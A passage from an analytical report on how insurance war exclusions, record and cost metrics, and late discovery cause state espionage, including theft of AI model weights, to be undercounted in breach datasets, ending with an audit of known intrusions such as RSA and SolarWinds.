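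The clauses differ in which cyber operations they exclude. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) excludes any loss "arising from a cyber operation". The other three clauses exclude operations that are part of a war or of "the immediate preparation for a war", and operations that make a country an "impacted state". A country is an impacted state if the operation had a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service.

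The table shows how the clauses apply to two attacks. In one, a state shuts down another country's banks and hospitals. In the other, a state copies a software company's source code and leaves everything running.

| LMA clause | What it excludes | Does the insurer pay after the shutdown? | Does the insurer pay after the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | War and every state cyber operation | No | No |
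| No. 2 | War and operations that create an impacted state; a separate limit applies to other state operations | No | Up to the limit, or nothing if the limit is blank |
| No. 3 | The same as No. 2, with no separate limit | No | Yes |
| No. 4 | The same as No. 3, except for computers outside the impacted state | Only for computers in other countries | Yes |

"Yes" here means that the insurer pays whatever the policy normally covers.

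Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, the policy does not cover other state operations unless someone fills in a limit for them. A company could therefore buy a clause that looks less strict than No. 1 and get no more cover for state espionage.

NotPetya shows how the exception in the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* might work. If NotPetya did major damage to Ukraine's essential services, the clause would exclude Merck's losses on computers in Ukraine but not those elsewhere. The exception doesn't apply to war, so if a court found that Russia launched NotPetya as part of its armed conflict with Ukraine, Merck would lose cover for its computers in every country.

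The wording has narrowed a little since 2021. The Lloyd's Market Association's original version of exclusion No. 2 also excluded "retaliatory cyber operations between any specified states", which the 2023 text dropped. That phrase could have excluded a wide range of spying, since a state can easily describe its hacking as a response to another's.

Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (May 2024) sorted the clauses in use into seven types. Lloyd's banned clauses that covered cyberattacks outside the warring countries during a conventional war, and policies with no suitable clause. It continued to allow Type 1, which excludes all state-backed attacks, and three types with narrower exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association still listed the same four types as compliant in August 2026.

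Most of the clauses that insurers have drafted themselves are narrow. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) has about 30 entries, including wordings from AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Zurich, and the LMA's own No. 1 is the only one of Type 1. Johansmeyer's description of the market as "not specifically excluding" economic espionage is therefore accurate for most wordings but not for No. 1. The list doesn't show how many policies use each clause, so No. 1 may be more widely used than its single entry suggests. In Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*, a speaker named Miller thought No. 1 would suit "a significant number of contracts", partly because No. 4 was the most complex and would cause the most hesitation. Syndicates report their use of each type to Lloyd's twice a year, so Lloyd's could show how common each type is by publishing totals.

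Wordings from outside the LMA are often more favorable to victims of spying. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) defines a cyber operation as one that disrupts, denies, degrades, manipulates or destroys information. The definition omits copying, so a spy who only copied files would not trigger the exclusion. CyberAcuView, which pooled the claims for Verizon's study, has a model policy that Lloyd's classes as Type 5. Type 5 clauses depend on whether a state responded with force and whether infrastructure failed widely, and the theft of a design would hardly ever lead to either.

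### When spying could trigger a narrow clause

The essential-services test in the narrower LMA clauses requires disruption to a service's "availability, integrity or delivery". Copying source code harms only its confidentiality, so this test seems unlikely to exclude claims for quiet theft. The other tests are more likely to exclude them.

An operation can also create an impacted state through its effect on "the security or defence of that state", even if nothing stops working. China's theft of F-35 files is an obvious candidate. An insurer could argue that the theft of an AI developer's model weights also qualifies if the model could help design weapons or find software flaws. The developer would reply that one stolen model doesn't have a "major detrimental impact" on a country's defence. The 2023 clauses don't define that phrase, so neither side could be sure of winning.

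Several versions of the exclusion remove most of this risk. Some of the AIG and Zurich wordings on the LMA's list do not apply when an operation "solely impacts the insured", so a policy with such wording would still cover a developer that was the only victim.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on what the whole operation did, so one victim's cover can depend on who else the spies hit. The SolarWinds campaign reached US government agencies as well as companies. If its effect on national security had been serious enough, a narrow clause could have excluded the claims of every American company in the campaign, including one that lost only a few emails. Large campaigns account for many known cases of espionage, so such exclusions could affect base rates estimated from insurers' records.

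The last condition that can trigger the exclusion is war. If a state copied the plans of a power network just before an invasion, it would be preparing for war, and the victim could lose its cover even though nothing was damaged. Ordinary industrial espionage is very unlikely to meet this condition.

### Insurers' reasons and policyholders' objections

Insurers worry most about an attack that hits thousands of customers at once, because premiums from the unaffected customers can't pay for it. Lloyd's argues that states may design attacks to disrupt other countries, which makes such widespread failures more likely, but it acknowledges that "not all state-backed cyber-attacks pose a systemic risk". The argument is much weaker for spying, where the insured cost is usually one investigation per victim, although a campaign like SolarWinds can lead to many investigations at once.

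Some lawyers object to the Merck ruling on different grounds. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* argues that the trial court invented a requirement for "traditional" warfare and ignored the meaning of "hostile". Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) suggests that an English court might well have reached a different conclusion. Clearer wording helps insurers whichever court is right.

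Policyholders' lawyers object mainly to the exclusions' breadth and vagueness. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) describes the Lloyd's requirement as an attempt to broaden the traditional exclusion. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) found none of the four original clauses very friendly to policyholders, and Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) warned that undefined terms would lead to disputes. The broker Marsh, which negotiated changes with Munich Re, expressed concern in *Moving towards clarity* that the clauses could accidentally exclude attacks unrelated to war. Clause No. 1 excludes such attacks deliberately.

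The LMA publishes each clause in two versions, which differ in whether they set a rule for deciding that a state was responsible. Under the "A" version, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. The insurer doesn't have to wait for such a statement, but it must still prove that the exclusion applies. The "B" version has no rule on attribution, and Lloyd's requires syndicates that use it to explain how they will attribute attacks.

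Insurers can prove state responsibility less easily for espionage than for an attack like NotPetya. Governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya within a year, but they often say nothing about covert data theft, and insurers can't see any classified evidence.

### Has any insurer used the clauses?

An exclusion could reduce the number of state attacks identified in claims records if the insurer refuses the claim, the company never files one, or the company files but avoids naming a state. Only refusals are documented, and those were made under the older exclusion wording.

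The clearest cases of insurers refusing to pay are Merck and Mondelez, and both were about destruction. No court ruling or confirmed refusal under the new clauses seems to have become public. The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that the cyber wordings were "largely untested" and that it expected disputes. It also noted that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War, which they would struggle to apply to spying if other courts follow the Merck ruling.

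The conflict in Iran has produced possible test cases. In March 2026, a group linked to Iran attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) reported that the group claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data, and that it demanded no ransom. In April, *Iran Conflict Will Test 'Cyberwar' Insurance Exclusions* (Croucher, 2026) reported a ratings agency's warning that the conflict could test the new clauses. Insurance Day's *Cyber underwriters remain confident in war exclusions* (2026) reported that underwriters trusted their wording, but their confidence is not evidence that they have used it.

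The case closest to espionage is a US indictment of 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards for breaking into commercial targets. In *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, Rosanes (August 2026) concluded that cyber policies should probably pay for such intrusions. Claims tend to stall because attribution takes time, and because a company with several insurers may have a different exclusion in each policy.

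An insurer also has little reason to fight over a small claim. The hypothetical chip designer in the previous section received only $350,000. Because the FBI had identified the intruders, an insurer using No. 1 would have a good case for refusing to pay. An insurer using No. 4 would have to show major harm to national security, and the experts and lawyers could easily cost more than the claim.

A claim refused under a war exclusion might still appear in the insurer's records. Simmons & Simmons says insurers may pay the first response costs while reserving the right to deny cover later, so the claim could have a recorded payment before any dispute over the exclusion. If the insurer paid nothing, the claim would be among the zero-dollar claims that Verizon left out of its cost analysis.

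There is no comparable evidence that companies fail to notify their insurers because they expect a refusal. Merck gave notice in July 2017, within about five weeks of the attack, and Mondelez also gave prompt notice. But both had losses large enough to justify years of litigation, and both could argue that their policies covered the damage. A company with exclusion No. 1 in its policy and a forensic bill barely above its retention might reasonably not notify its insurer. That decision would leave no public trace, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it never happens.

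A company could also file a claim without naming a state, perhaps by asking investigators to describe how the intruder got in but not who it was. The "A" version of the clauses makes this tempting, because the victim's own forensic report could become the insurer's best evidence for denying the claim. The nearest thing to a documented example is Merck's denial in court that Russia was responsible, an ordinary legal argument that doesn't show anyone suppressed a finding. Some companies have the opposite incentive, because blaming a foreign intelligence service makes a breach look harder to prevent.

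If victims do avoid naming states, the number of claims would stay the same, but fewer would be recognised as espionage. The same could happen in the DBIR, which gets some of its cases from forensic firms and insurers.

Suppose a fifth of cyber policies contained clause No. 1, and insurers could prove a state's involvement in half of the spying claims on those policies and refused every one. The clause would then remove roughly a tenth of spying claims. The exclusions would probably have to be much broader, or insurers much keener to enforce them, to distort the records as much as Verizon's omission of zero-dollar claims, which are 45% of the total.

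## Do records exposed and dollars lost measure the damage of espionage?

Records exposed and dollars lost mostly measure how much work a breach creates for the victim, and the theft of a secret may create very little. If spies copy an AI model's weights and someone reports it, a dataset may list the breach with zero records exposed and a modest bill for investigators. Some studies also leave out breaches that look small, so underestimating the damage from spying leads them to underestimate how often it happens.

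### What counts as a record

A record is usually one entry about one person, such as a patient's file. VERIS coders enter the number of records affected for each type of data, and VERIS's *Security Attributes* calls the type and amount of data "central to assessing impact". Companies also measure a breach's size by this count. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) supports its claim that Indian breaches "grew in scale" by citing a rise in the average number of records from 38,200 to 39,500.

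The annual breach study that IBM now publishes has widened its definition of a record. The 2011 edition, quoted in Dissent's *Good news for breached entities* (2012), defined a record as information identifying an individual. IBM's *2018 Cost of Data Breach Study* (2018) still required at least 1,000 lost or stolen records containing personal information. By 2025 the definition also covered confidential corporate data, so a stolen design could count, although IBM's examples were still a customer database and a health record.

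Nobody has a sensible way to count model weights in records, because a developer could treat them as one file or as a trillion separate numbers. IBM's 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report put the cost of stolen intellectual property at $178 per record, the highest of any data type. At that rate, the theft would cost $178 if the weights were one record and $178 trillion if each number were a record. IBM warns against applying its per-record costs to breaches of millions of records, which rules out the larger figure, but the smaller one isn't a credible estimate either.

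Record counts are a poor guide to cost even for personal data. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, reports in *The True Cost of a Data Breach* that a model based on the price per record explained 13% of the variation in breach costs for 2013 and 2% for 2014. It also quotes Cyentia as saying that a single cost-per-record metric "simply doesn't work".

### How IBM arrives at $4.99 million

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives the average cost of a breach as $4.99 million, a record high. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathered the data from 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

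For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon recruited organisations and conducted 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches. For each kind of expense, interviewees marked a point on a number line instead of giving an exact amount, which kept their company's figures confidential. They estimated indirect costs separately. Ponemon sorted the expenses into four categories: detection and escalation, notification, post-breach response and lost business.

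Several of these choices tend to leave out the cost of copied secrets. IBM limits the cost factors to business operations involving personal information, so they don't include the value of research. It also excludes very small and very large breaches. Breaches in the 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). A theft that exposes no countable records would fall below that range.

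The sample has other limits that affect every kind of breach. IBM states that it probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes and that it is not a statistical sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. IBM defines a breach more loosely than Verizon does, as an event that potentially puts data at risk. Because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the study can't show how often breaches happen.

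That limit applies to IBM's figures on AI too. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 21% of the breaches involved AI systems, training data or infrastructure, up from 13% a year earlier. The most expensive of these, at $6.07 million on average, were "model inversion" attacks, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from a model. That average covers the loss of data inside the model, so it doesn't estimate the loss when someone copies the model itself.

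### Intellectual property in a third of breaches

Security Management reports that attackers took intellectual property in 32% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 edition, compared with 52% for customers' personal data. Thieves other than spies probably account for most of the intellectual property cases, about 193 of 602 breaches, so the 32% does not measure espionage's share of breaches.

Ransomware gangs are the most obvious of these thieves. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that 39% of organisations had a ransomware incident and that attackers used intellectual property to pressure victims in 31% of those, or about 73 cases. Accidents can also expose intellectual property. Human error and IT failures caused 45% of breaches, according to Underhill (2026) in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. If those breaches exposed intellectual property as often as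 attacks did, they would account for about 87 of the 193 cases. That would leave about 33 cases, roughly 5% of the sample, for spies, dishonest employees and ordinary hackers combined. The true number could be higher, since accidents may expose designs less often than attacks do.

The percentage also fell from 43% in IBM's 2024 edition to 33% in the 2025 edition. Ponemon recruits a different group of organisations each year, so some of that fall may be due to the change in participants.

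### Pricing a theft of model weights

Suppose an AI developer has spent $1 billion on a model, and a foreign state copies the weights without accessing any personal data or damaging anything. The table compares invented costs for this theft with the averages from IBM's 2025 edition.

| Category | 2025 average | Stolen weights | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million | $2 million | Investigators must search months of logs |
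| Notification | $0.39 million | $0.05 million | Only officials need a report |
| Post-breach response | $1.20 million | $0.25 million | Lawyers, but no credit monitoring or help desk |
| Lost business | $1.38 million | $0 | The model stays online and customers don't know |
| Total | $4.44 million | $2.3 million | |

By this measure, losing a $1 billion model is about half as serious as an average breach. Someone recording the loss in VERIS would enter zero personal data records and probably leave the number of secret records blank.

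The developer spends little on its response because it still has its model, but most of the harm comes later and to others. If the state gives the model to its own companies, the developer's competitors may also lose sales. The F5 theft could similarly help intruders attack F5's customers.

CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of earlier cost studies, notes that losses build up over several years after an incident, especially when there are lawsuits. IBM published its 2026 report five months after the last breach in its sample. IBM's interviewees can estimate how many customers they will lose, but they can hardly know what a foreign rival will sell in 2030.

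The choice of measure can determine how much a developer spends on security. At a hypothetical theft rate of 2% a year, a developer that counts only the response bill has an expected loss of $46,000 a year, less than the salary of one security engineer. Counting the full $1 billion raises the expected loss to $20 million a year. That figure may well be too high, but a developer that used the lower one would have almost no financial reason to protect its weights.

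### How size limits remove spying from the count

Many studies exclude breaches below a minimum size so that trivial ones don't dominate the results, but a spy's theft of a design can look trivial if it exposes few people's records. Suppose a database holds 1,000 breaches, 100 of them espionage. An analyst keeps only those that exposed at least 1,000 people's records, which leaves 20 of the espionage cases and 500 of the other 900. Espionage's share of the breaches falls from 10% to under 4%. The estimated rate of espionage per company would be too low by a factor of five, even before counting any thefts that never reached the database.

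The filter also leaves only cases in which spies took large amounts of personal data, perhaps to identify another country's officials. An AI developer worried about theft of its model weights would learn very little from these 20 cases.

IBM's range of record counts and the 10,000-person minimum in the ISS study of share prices both leave out smaller breaches. Dollar limits can also leave out incidents, as when Verizon set aside zero-dollar claims. Breach laws that set a minimum number of affected people filter out small breaches before researchers see any data. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes* calls personal data's place at the top of its list of stolen data "a self-fulfilling curse", partly because breaches of customer data are the ones companies must disclose.

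A blank record count can also hide a theft of model weights. Software that treats blanks as zeros puts the theft at the bottom of any ranking by size, and software that discards incomplete rows leaves it out entirely. The DBIR's rules for including incidents don't depend on size, so this problem should affect it less.

### The case for dollar figures

Dollar figures are useful for comparing losses as different as a ransomware attack, a lost laptop and a fire. CISA's review, for example, found that cyber losses were generally smaller than other operational losses, such as those from fraud or faulty products. Outsiders can check some of the figures, because forensic firms send invoices and insurers approve payments. Dollar figures also measure the cost of responding to an incident well, which is part of the cost of espionage.

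CISA wants loss data for individual incidents so that organisations can compare the cost of a security measure with the losses it prevents. This data can be useful even when model weights are stolen, because the response cost is a minimum estimate of the loss. If a monitoring system costs $460,000 a year, preventing one $2.3 million response bill every five years pays for it, even without counting the value of the model.

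The Ponemon Institute (2015), responding to criticism of its method in Verizon's 2015 DBIR, argued that insurance claims record only direct costs and that many companies have no insurance, whereas its own method also captures indirect costs. It added that its average fell within Verizon's estimated range for breaches of 10,000 to 100,000 records. If so, the agreement between two quite different methods is some reason to trust both for mid-sized breaches of personal data, but neither estimated the value of the secrets that spies take.

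Published dollar figures are hard to compare, however. CISA found average costs per incident in US data ranging from $394,000 to $19.9 million, depending on the source. IBM's average of $4.99 million is about 60 times the $83,000 median that Verizon calculated from insurance claims. Much of that gap arises because a few enormous losses pull up an average but barely affect a median. Verizon notes that the average of its claims would be in the millions. A developer that mixes averages and medians in one risk model could misestimate even response costs by a large factor.

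### Other ways to measure the harm

Some risk models have a category for the loss of a secret. Black Kite's *Magnitude of a Cyber Breach* (2023) summarises FAIR, a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money, which divides losses into productivity, response, replacement, competitive advantage, fines and judgements, and reputation. The consulting firm Deloitte lists 14 factors, including damage from lost intellectual property, and acknowledges that the less tangible ones are hard to quantify. A company using either list still needs someone to estimate what the secret was worth.

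Replacement cost, the cost of creating the secret again, is the easiest number to find because the developer knows what it spent. For the stolen model it is $1 billion. But the developer still has the model, and replacement cost is a poor guide to a secret's value. If a free model with the same abilities comes out four months later, the stolen copy is soon worth little. A training technique that two researchers found in a month might cost almost nothing to replace and still save a rival years.

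Lead time is closer than records or dollars to what an AI developer loses when a state steals its model. If the state's engineers would have needed 12 months to build an equal model, the theft saves them 12 months, or only four if an equal free model comes out four months after the theft. The state may save even less if it doesn't have enough chips to run the model. To use this measure, the developer has to know how far behind the thief was and what the thief can do with the copy, but it may not even know who the thief is.

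The thief's gain raises the same problem, and it can differ greatly from the harm the theft causes. A rival that copies a design might earn $20 million from it while driving down prices and costing the victim $150 million. A state that uses stolen model weights for cyberattacks might gain a few passwords while the targets of those attacks spend billions on repairs.

The harm to a whole country is even harder to estimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Passman (2014) stressed how difficult it is to calculate the extent and impact of trade secret theft. CISA found that estimates of the yearly cost of all cyber incidents to the United States ranged from under $1 billion to more than $242 billion, with some even higher, and concluded that they could not serve as a baseline for weighing costs against benefits.

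The most practical alternative for estimating how often secrets are stolen is to record what kind of data the intruder took. VERIS already has a data type called "Secrets", so an analyst can count those breaches whatever they cost and however many records they exposed. The count depends on how much the investigation finds, since a coder can't enter "Secrets" if nobody knows which files left the network. Verizon also notes that internal company data, such as emails and business documents, appears more often than secrets in its figures, and an intruder who copies a whole file server may take both. The label also doesn't show how important a secret is, so an analyst would have to read each case to tell a supplier's price list from the weights of an AI model.

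## How do late discovery and outside discovery lower the count?

Late discovery can keep a theft out of breach data. By the time the victim learns of it, the publisher may have finished that year's count, or the logs that could confirm the theft may have expired. Many victims of spying learn of it only because an outsider tells them, and some never learn of it. Ransomware victims usually find out quickly, so these delays lower espionage's share of recorded breaches as well as the number of espionage cases recorded.

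### How long spies go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is inside a network before someone discovers the intrusion. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, gives dwell times for the targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days for all cases, and 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These figures come from companies that hired Mandiant, which aren't a random sample of victims.

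Some campaigns last far longer. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a back door planted on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Espionage groups deliberately target routers and VPN servers, which usually can't run the software that companies use to monitor laptops, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Verizon's chronology for the 2026 DBIR includes Weaver Ant, a group linked to China that kept its access to a network for four years.

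Verizon's older *2020-2021 Cyber-Espionage Report*, which combined seven editions of the DBIR from 2014 to 2020, also found that espionage breaches took longer to discover than breaches in general. Victims took months or years to discover 69% of espionage breaches, and years to discover 39%. For breaches in general, the typical range was days to months. Verizon had a discovery time for only 125 of its 1,580 espionage breaches (8%), compared with 18% of all breaches. Those 125 may not be typical, since a victim that can date the start of an intrusion probably had better evidence than most.

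### Who raises the alarm

Ransomware gangs announce themselves to get paid, and the locked files would reveal the attack even if they didn't. Spies usually avoid disrupting anything. In the seven editions that Verizon combined, 1% of espionage breaches affected the availability of data or systems, compared with 7% of all breaches.

Mandiant recorded who first alerted the victim:

| Who raised the alarm | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 |
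|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Mandiant gives no separate figures for espionage, but the table can be used to work out a range for cases other than ransomware. Attackers alerted 44% of ransomware victims but only 14% of all victims, so ransomware made up at most about a third of the cases. Outsiders must therefore have alerted between 34% and 43% of the other victims. The median dwell time was 25 days when an outsider alerted the company and nine days when the company found the intruder itself.

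Outsiders are good at noticing stolen money. Banks can compare fraudulent card payments, find the shop where all the cards were used and warn its owner. Verizon points out that no similar service looks for stolen trade secrets. Police, fraud detection and customers uncovered 62% of all breaches in its seven-edition dataset, but police uncovered only 4% of the espionage breaches.

The most common way of discovering espionage was "suspicious traffic", at 48%, followed by antivirus software at 23%. Verizon's chart does not show who noticed the traffic, but Verizon writes that outsiders are more likely than victims to discover a breach, especially in espionage cases. For outsiders to have found more than half of the espionage cases, they must have noticed at least two thirds of the suspicious traffic.

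An outsider can recognise an intrusion only by having something to compare it with. If a security firm finds a new back door at one company, it can look for the same program at others, so a spy who reuses tools risks exposing every victim at once. Outsiders have far less to find when a tool is built for a single target. Recorded espionage therefore probably over-represents large campaigns relative to the tailored intrusions that an AI developer has most reason to fear.

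A warning may also contain too little evidence for the incident to count as a breach. A government agency that seizes a hacker's server might see that a company's computers connected to it, but not what they sent. The company then knows it had an intruder but still has to prove that data left its network.

### Does the DBIR date a breach by when it happened?

Late discovery removes a case from an annual count only if the publisher assigns cases to the year of the intrusion. If the publisher uses the year of discovery, the case appears in a later edition instead.

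The DBIR probably assigns incidents to an edition by the date they occurred. Verizon writes that the incidents in its 2026 edition "took place between" 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and its *Helpful guidance* (2024) uses the same wording for the 2024 edition. VERIS's *Response*, which documents this part of the coding vocabulary, defines the incident date as the moment an attacker first compromised an asset and suggests using that date for yearly statistics. The VCDB's list of fields, *vcdb-merged.json*, likewise includes the date the incident first occurred and records discovery as the time that passed afterwards.

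Verizon may not apply the rule strictly, though. Its methodology requires an incident to fall within the reporting period but doesn't specify which date determines this, and the only date information VERIS requires coders to enter is a year.

The espionage breaches that took years to discover are better evidence that Verizon's cutoff is somewhat flexible. If Verizon stopped collecting cases 120 days after the reporting year, an intrusion on the first day of that year would have to be discovered within 485 days, or about 16 months, to be counted. Yet 39% of the espionage breaches with a known discovery time took years to discover. A few of those may have taken between 12 and 16 months, but Verizon probably added others to earlier years' data after the cutoff or dated them in some other way.

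The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), which tracks US data breaches, counts each case in the year it enters the case in its database. Late cases therefore aren't lost, but the count lags behind events. If spying grew by 20% a year and companies took 400 days on average to discover it, a count by year of discovery would be about 17% below the number of intrusions that began that year.

### A worked example of late discovery

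This example uses the 1,000 breaches from the illustration of the recording chain, 200 by spies and 800 by ransomware gangs, and spreads them evenly over the reporting year. Collection closes on 28 February, 120 days after the year ends, so an intrusion on the last day of the year must be discovered within 120 days to be counted.

Suppose also that dwell times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of discovery is the same every day however long the intruder has been inside. If the average dwell time is *T* days, the fraction of intrusions that come to light too late is

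(*T* / 365) × e^(−120/*T*) × (1 − e^(−365/*T*))

For spies with an average dwell time of 400 days, the fraction discovered too late to be counted is 1.096 × 0.741 × 0.598, or about 49%. The other 51% are discovered in time, with the chance falling from 70% for an intrusion on the first day of the reporting year to 26% for one on the last. For ransomware with an average dwell time of 10 days, the missed fraction is so close to zero that all 800 cases would be counted.

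The dataset would then contain 103 espionage breaches and 800 ransomware breaches. Espionage would appear to make up about 11% of breaches instead of its true share of 20%, and the estimated rate of espionage per company would be about half the true rate, even though no one misclassified a case or kept one secret.

Reopening the count later would recover most of the missing cases:

| When the count closes | Espionage breaches found, of 200 | Espionage share |
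|---|---|---|
| 120 days after the year ends | 103 | 11% |
| One year after that | 161 | 17% |
| Two years after that | 184 | 19% |

Adding late-discovered cases to old years creates a false trend if the newest year has had less time for its cases to be discovered. A chart comparing the 184 cases from an older year with the 103 from the latest one would show a 44% fall in spying that never happened. Comparing each year's share as first published avoids this, provided the collection period stays the same.

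Late discovery may also have affected Verizon's espionage report, where the company wrote that cyber-espionage appeared to be decreasing. Espionage was the motive in 10% of breaches in the 2020 edition, compared with 18% across all seven editions. Breaches added late to the earlier years could produce a gap of that size, but so could a change in contributors, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

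The 400-day average is close to the figure for BRICKSTORM and is probably too long for espionage in general. An exponential distribution with Mandiant's median of 122 days has an average of 176 days. With that average, 79% of the espionage cases would be discovered in time, and their share would appear to be 16%.

Real dwell times are also likely to vary more than a single exponential distribution allows, because some spies are much more careful than others. Suppose half have an average dwell time of 50 days and half have an average of 750. The overall average is still 400, but now 66% of cases are discovered in time. The dataset would include 99% of the careless spies' intrusions but only about a third of the careful spies'. An analyst would miss fewer cases than in the simpler example, but the data would underrepresent the most capable intruders.

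### When the logs have expired

A company that discovers an intrusion in time may still be unable to prove a theft. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant warns is too short to show how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in. Kutscher adds that it hides the full extent of the intrusion. The median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases is 122 days, so at least half of those victims would have lost the first month of evidence if they had kept their logs for only 90 days.

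That first month matters because intruders often take data early. Verizon found that in 88% of the espionage breaches with enough evidence to date the theft, the intruder first took data within minutes to weeks of getting in. There were only 43 such breaches, but if the figure is roughly right, the logs most likely to show the first theft are also the first to expire.

Some intruders make the problem worse by deleting logs or disguising changes to files, according to Mandiant. Others attack the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. They can copy a virtual computer's disk and search it elsewhere, without logging in to the virtual computer itself. Routers and similar equipment have little storage, so investigators may find few traces there even if nobody has deleted anything.

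Without proof that data left, these cases count only as incidents. In the worked example, about 63 of the 103 victims who found a spy in time would no longer have logs from the intruder's first day. If a third of those victims could never confirm a theft, 21 cases would drop out of the breach count, leaving 82 espionage breaches and lowering the share from 11% to about 9%.

Expired logs don't always hide a theft. A spy who keeps copying emails for a year will leave recent evidence as well as old, so the company can confirm a breach even if it can't tell how much it lost. Expired logs are more likely to hide a theft by a spy who takes one thing in the first week and then keeps quiet, as someone stealing a finished AI model's weights might.

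Missing logs can also lead companies to disclose too much. Mandiant warns that a company without proof of what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and notify people accordingly. A notification archive might then list a large leak of personal data that never happened. Such overreporting is unlikely to add cases of stolen designs or model weights.

Keeping logs for longer would help considerably, provided the intruder couldn't delete them and the company had logged the right systems. With dwell times averaging 400 days, only 20% of victims would discover an intruder before the logs from the first day of the intrusion expired if companies kept logs for 90 days, compared with 84% if they kept them for two years.

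### Intrusions that nobody finds

The worked example assumes that every victim eventually discovers the intrusion, which is too optimistic because a spy can copy the data, remove the tools and leave. If a quarter of the 200 espionage victims never found out, and the remaining 150 had the same delays and lost logs as before, only about 61 espionage breaches would reach the dataset. Their share would be 7% instead of 20%. The quarter is a guess, and no published source measures it.

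Dwell times can't supply the missing number because they cover only discovered intrusions. Suppose the median dwell time is 122 days for discovered cases, but only 60% of espionage intrusions are ever discovered. If dwell times among the discovered cases follow an exponential distribution, half of all intrusions would still be undiscovered after about 315 days. If fewer than half are ever discovered, the median time to discovery for all intrusions doesn't exist.

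The overall median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant links to the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases. Kutscher suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences. Better detection could also raise the median, because a security firm that learns to recognise an old back door will find intrusions that began years ago.

Late discovery also makes the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025 less reassuring. If spies had stolen weights at a steady rate throughout 2025 and victims took 400 days on average to notice, only about a third of those thefts would have come to light by 31 December, even if every victim had announced its loss as soon as it noticed.

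## How many known state intrusions at technology companies do these sources contain?

In a small audit of nine known state intrusions at technology companies, at least six appear in US securities filings and at least one appears in US state breach archives. The audit did not check the VCDB, and only Verizon and the insurers can search the DBIR or claims files for a named victim. The securities figure probably overstates how many state intrusions the filings cover, because an audit can include only intrusions that became public.

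### The rule for choosing cases

A case qualifies if the victim is a technology company and either the victim or a government publicly attributed the intrusion to a state. The cases come from statements by companies and officials, because a list drawn from a breach database would make that database look complete. Each company breached in a campaign counts as a separate case, as it would in a rate per firm-year.

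The nine are prominent cases, not a complete list or a random sample. The four technology companies that the SEC fined in 2024 over the SolarWinds campaign would also qualify. But their intrusions are well documented largely because the SEC objected to what the companies told investors about them, so including them would distort a test of securities filings.

### The nine intrusions

In March 2011, intruders stole information about SecurID tokens, which generate login codes, from RSA, the US security company that makes them. RSA's own staff found the intruders. Dissent (2021), in *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, reposted the opening of a WIRED account in which one analyst had been tracking the intruders for three or four days. RSA disclosed the theft in a securities filing, warning that the information could weaken the tokens but saying it did not believe the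 intruders had taken personal data, according to Security Magazine's *EMC's Antihacking Division is Hacked*. In October, RSA's executives blamed two groups that a nation-state had most likely funded, according to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011).

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders hid a back door in its updates, which gave them a way into its customers' networks. They had controlled at least one SolarWinds email account since December 2019, according to Axios' *Codebook*. Nobody noticed until a customer, the security firm FireEye, investigated its own breach a year later. SolarWinds told investors on 14 December 2020, and the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021.

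Intruders stole the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences and saw information identifying its government customers, according to Liang and Kerttunen (2024). FireEye discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 8 December 2020 in a securities filing, in which it blamed a state.

Microsoft searched its network after news of the SolarWinds breach. Microsoft (2021) wrote that the intruders had used some internal accounts to view source code, but that it had found no sign of changes to the code. It first disclosed the source code access in a blog post on 31 December 2020.

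In May 2023, a group based in China began using a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department noticed the forged logins in June, and Microsoft published a blog post about the intrusion in July. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group got the key, so the date of the theft is unknown.

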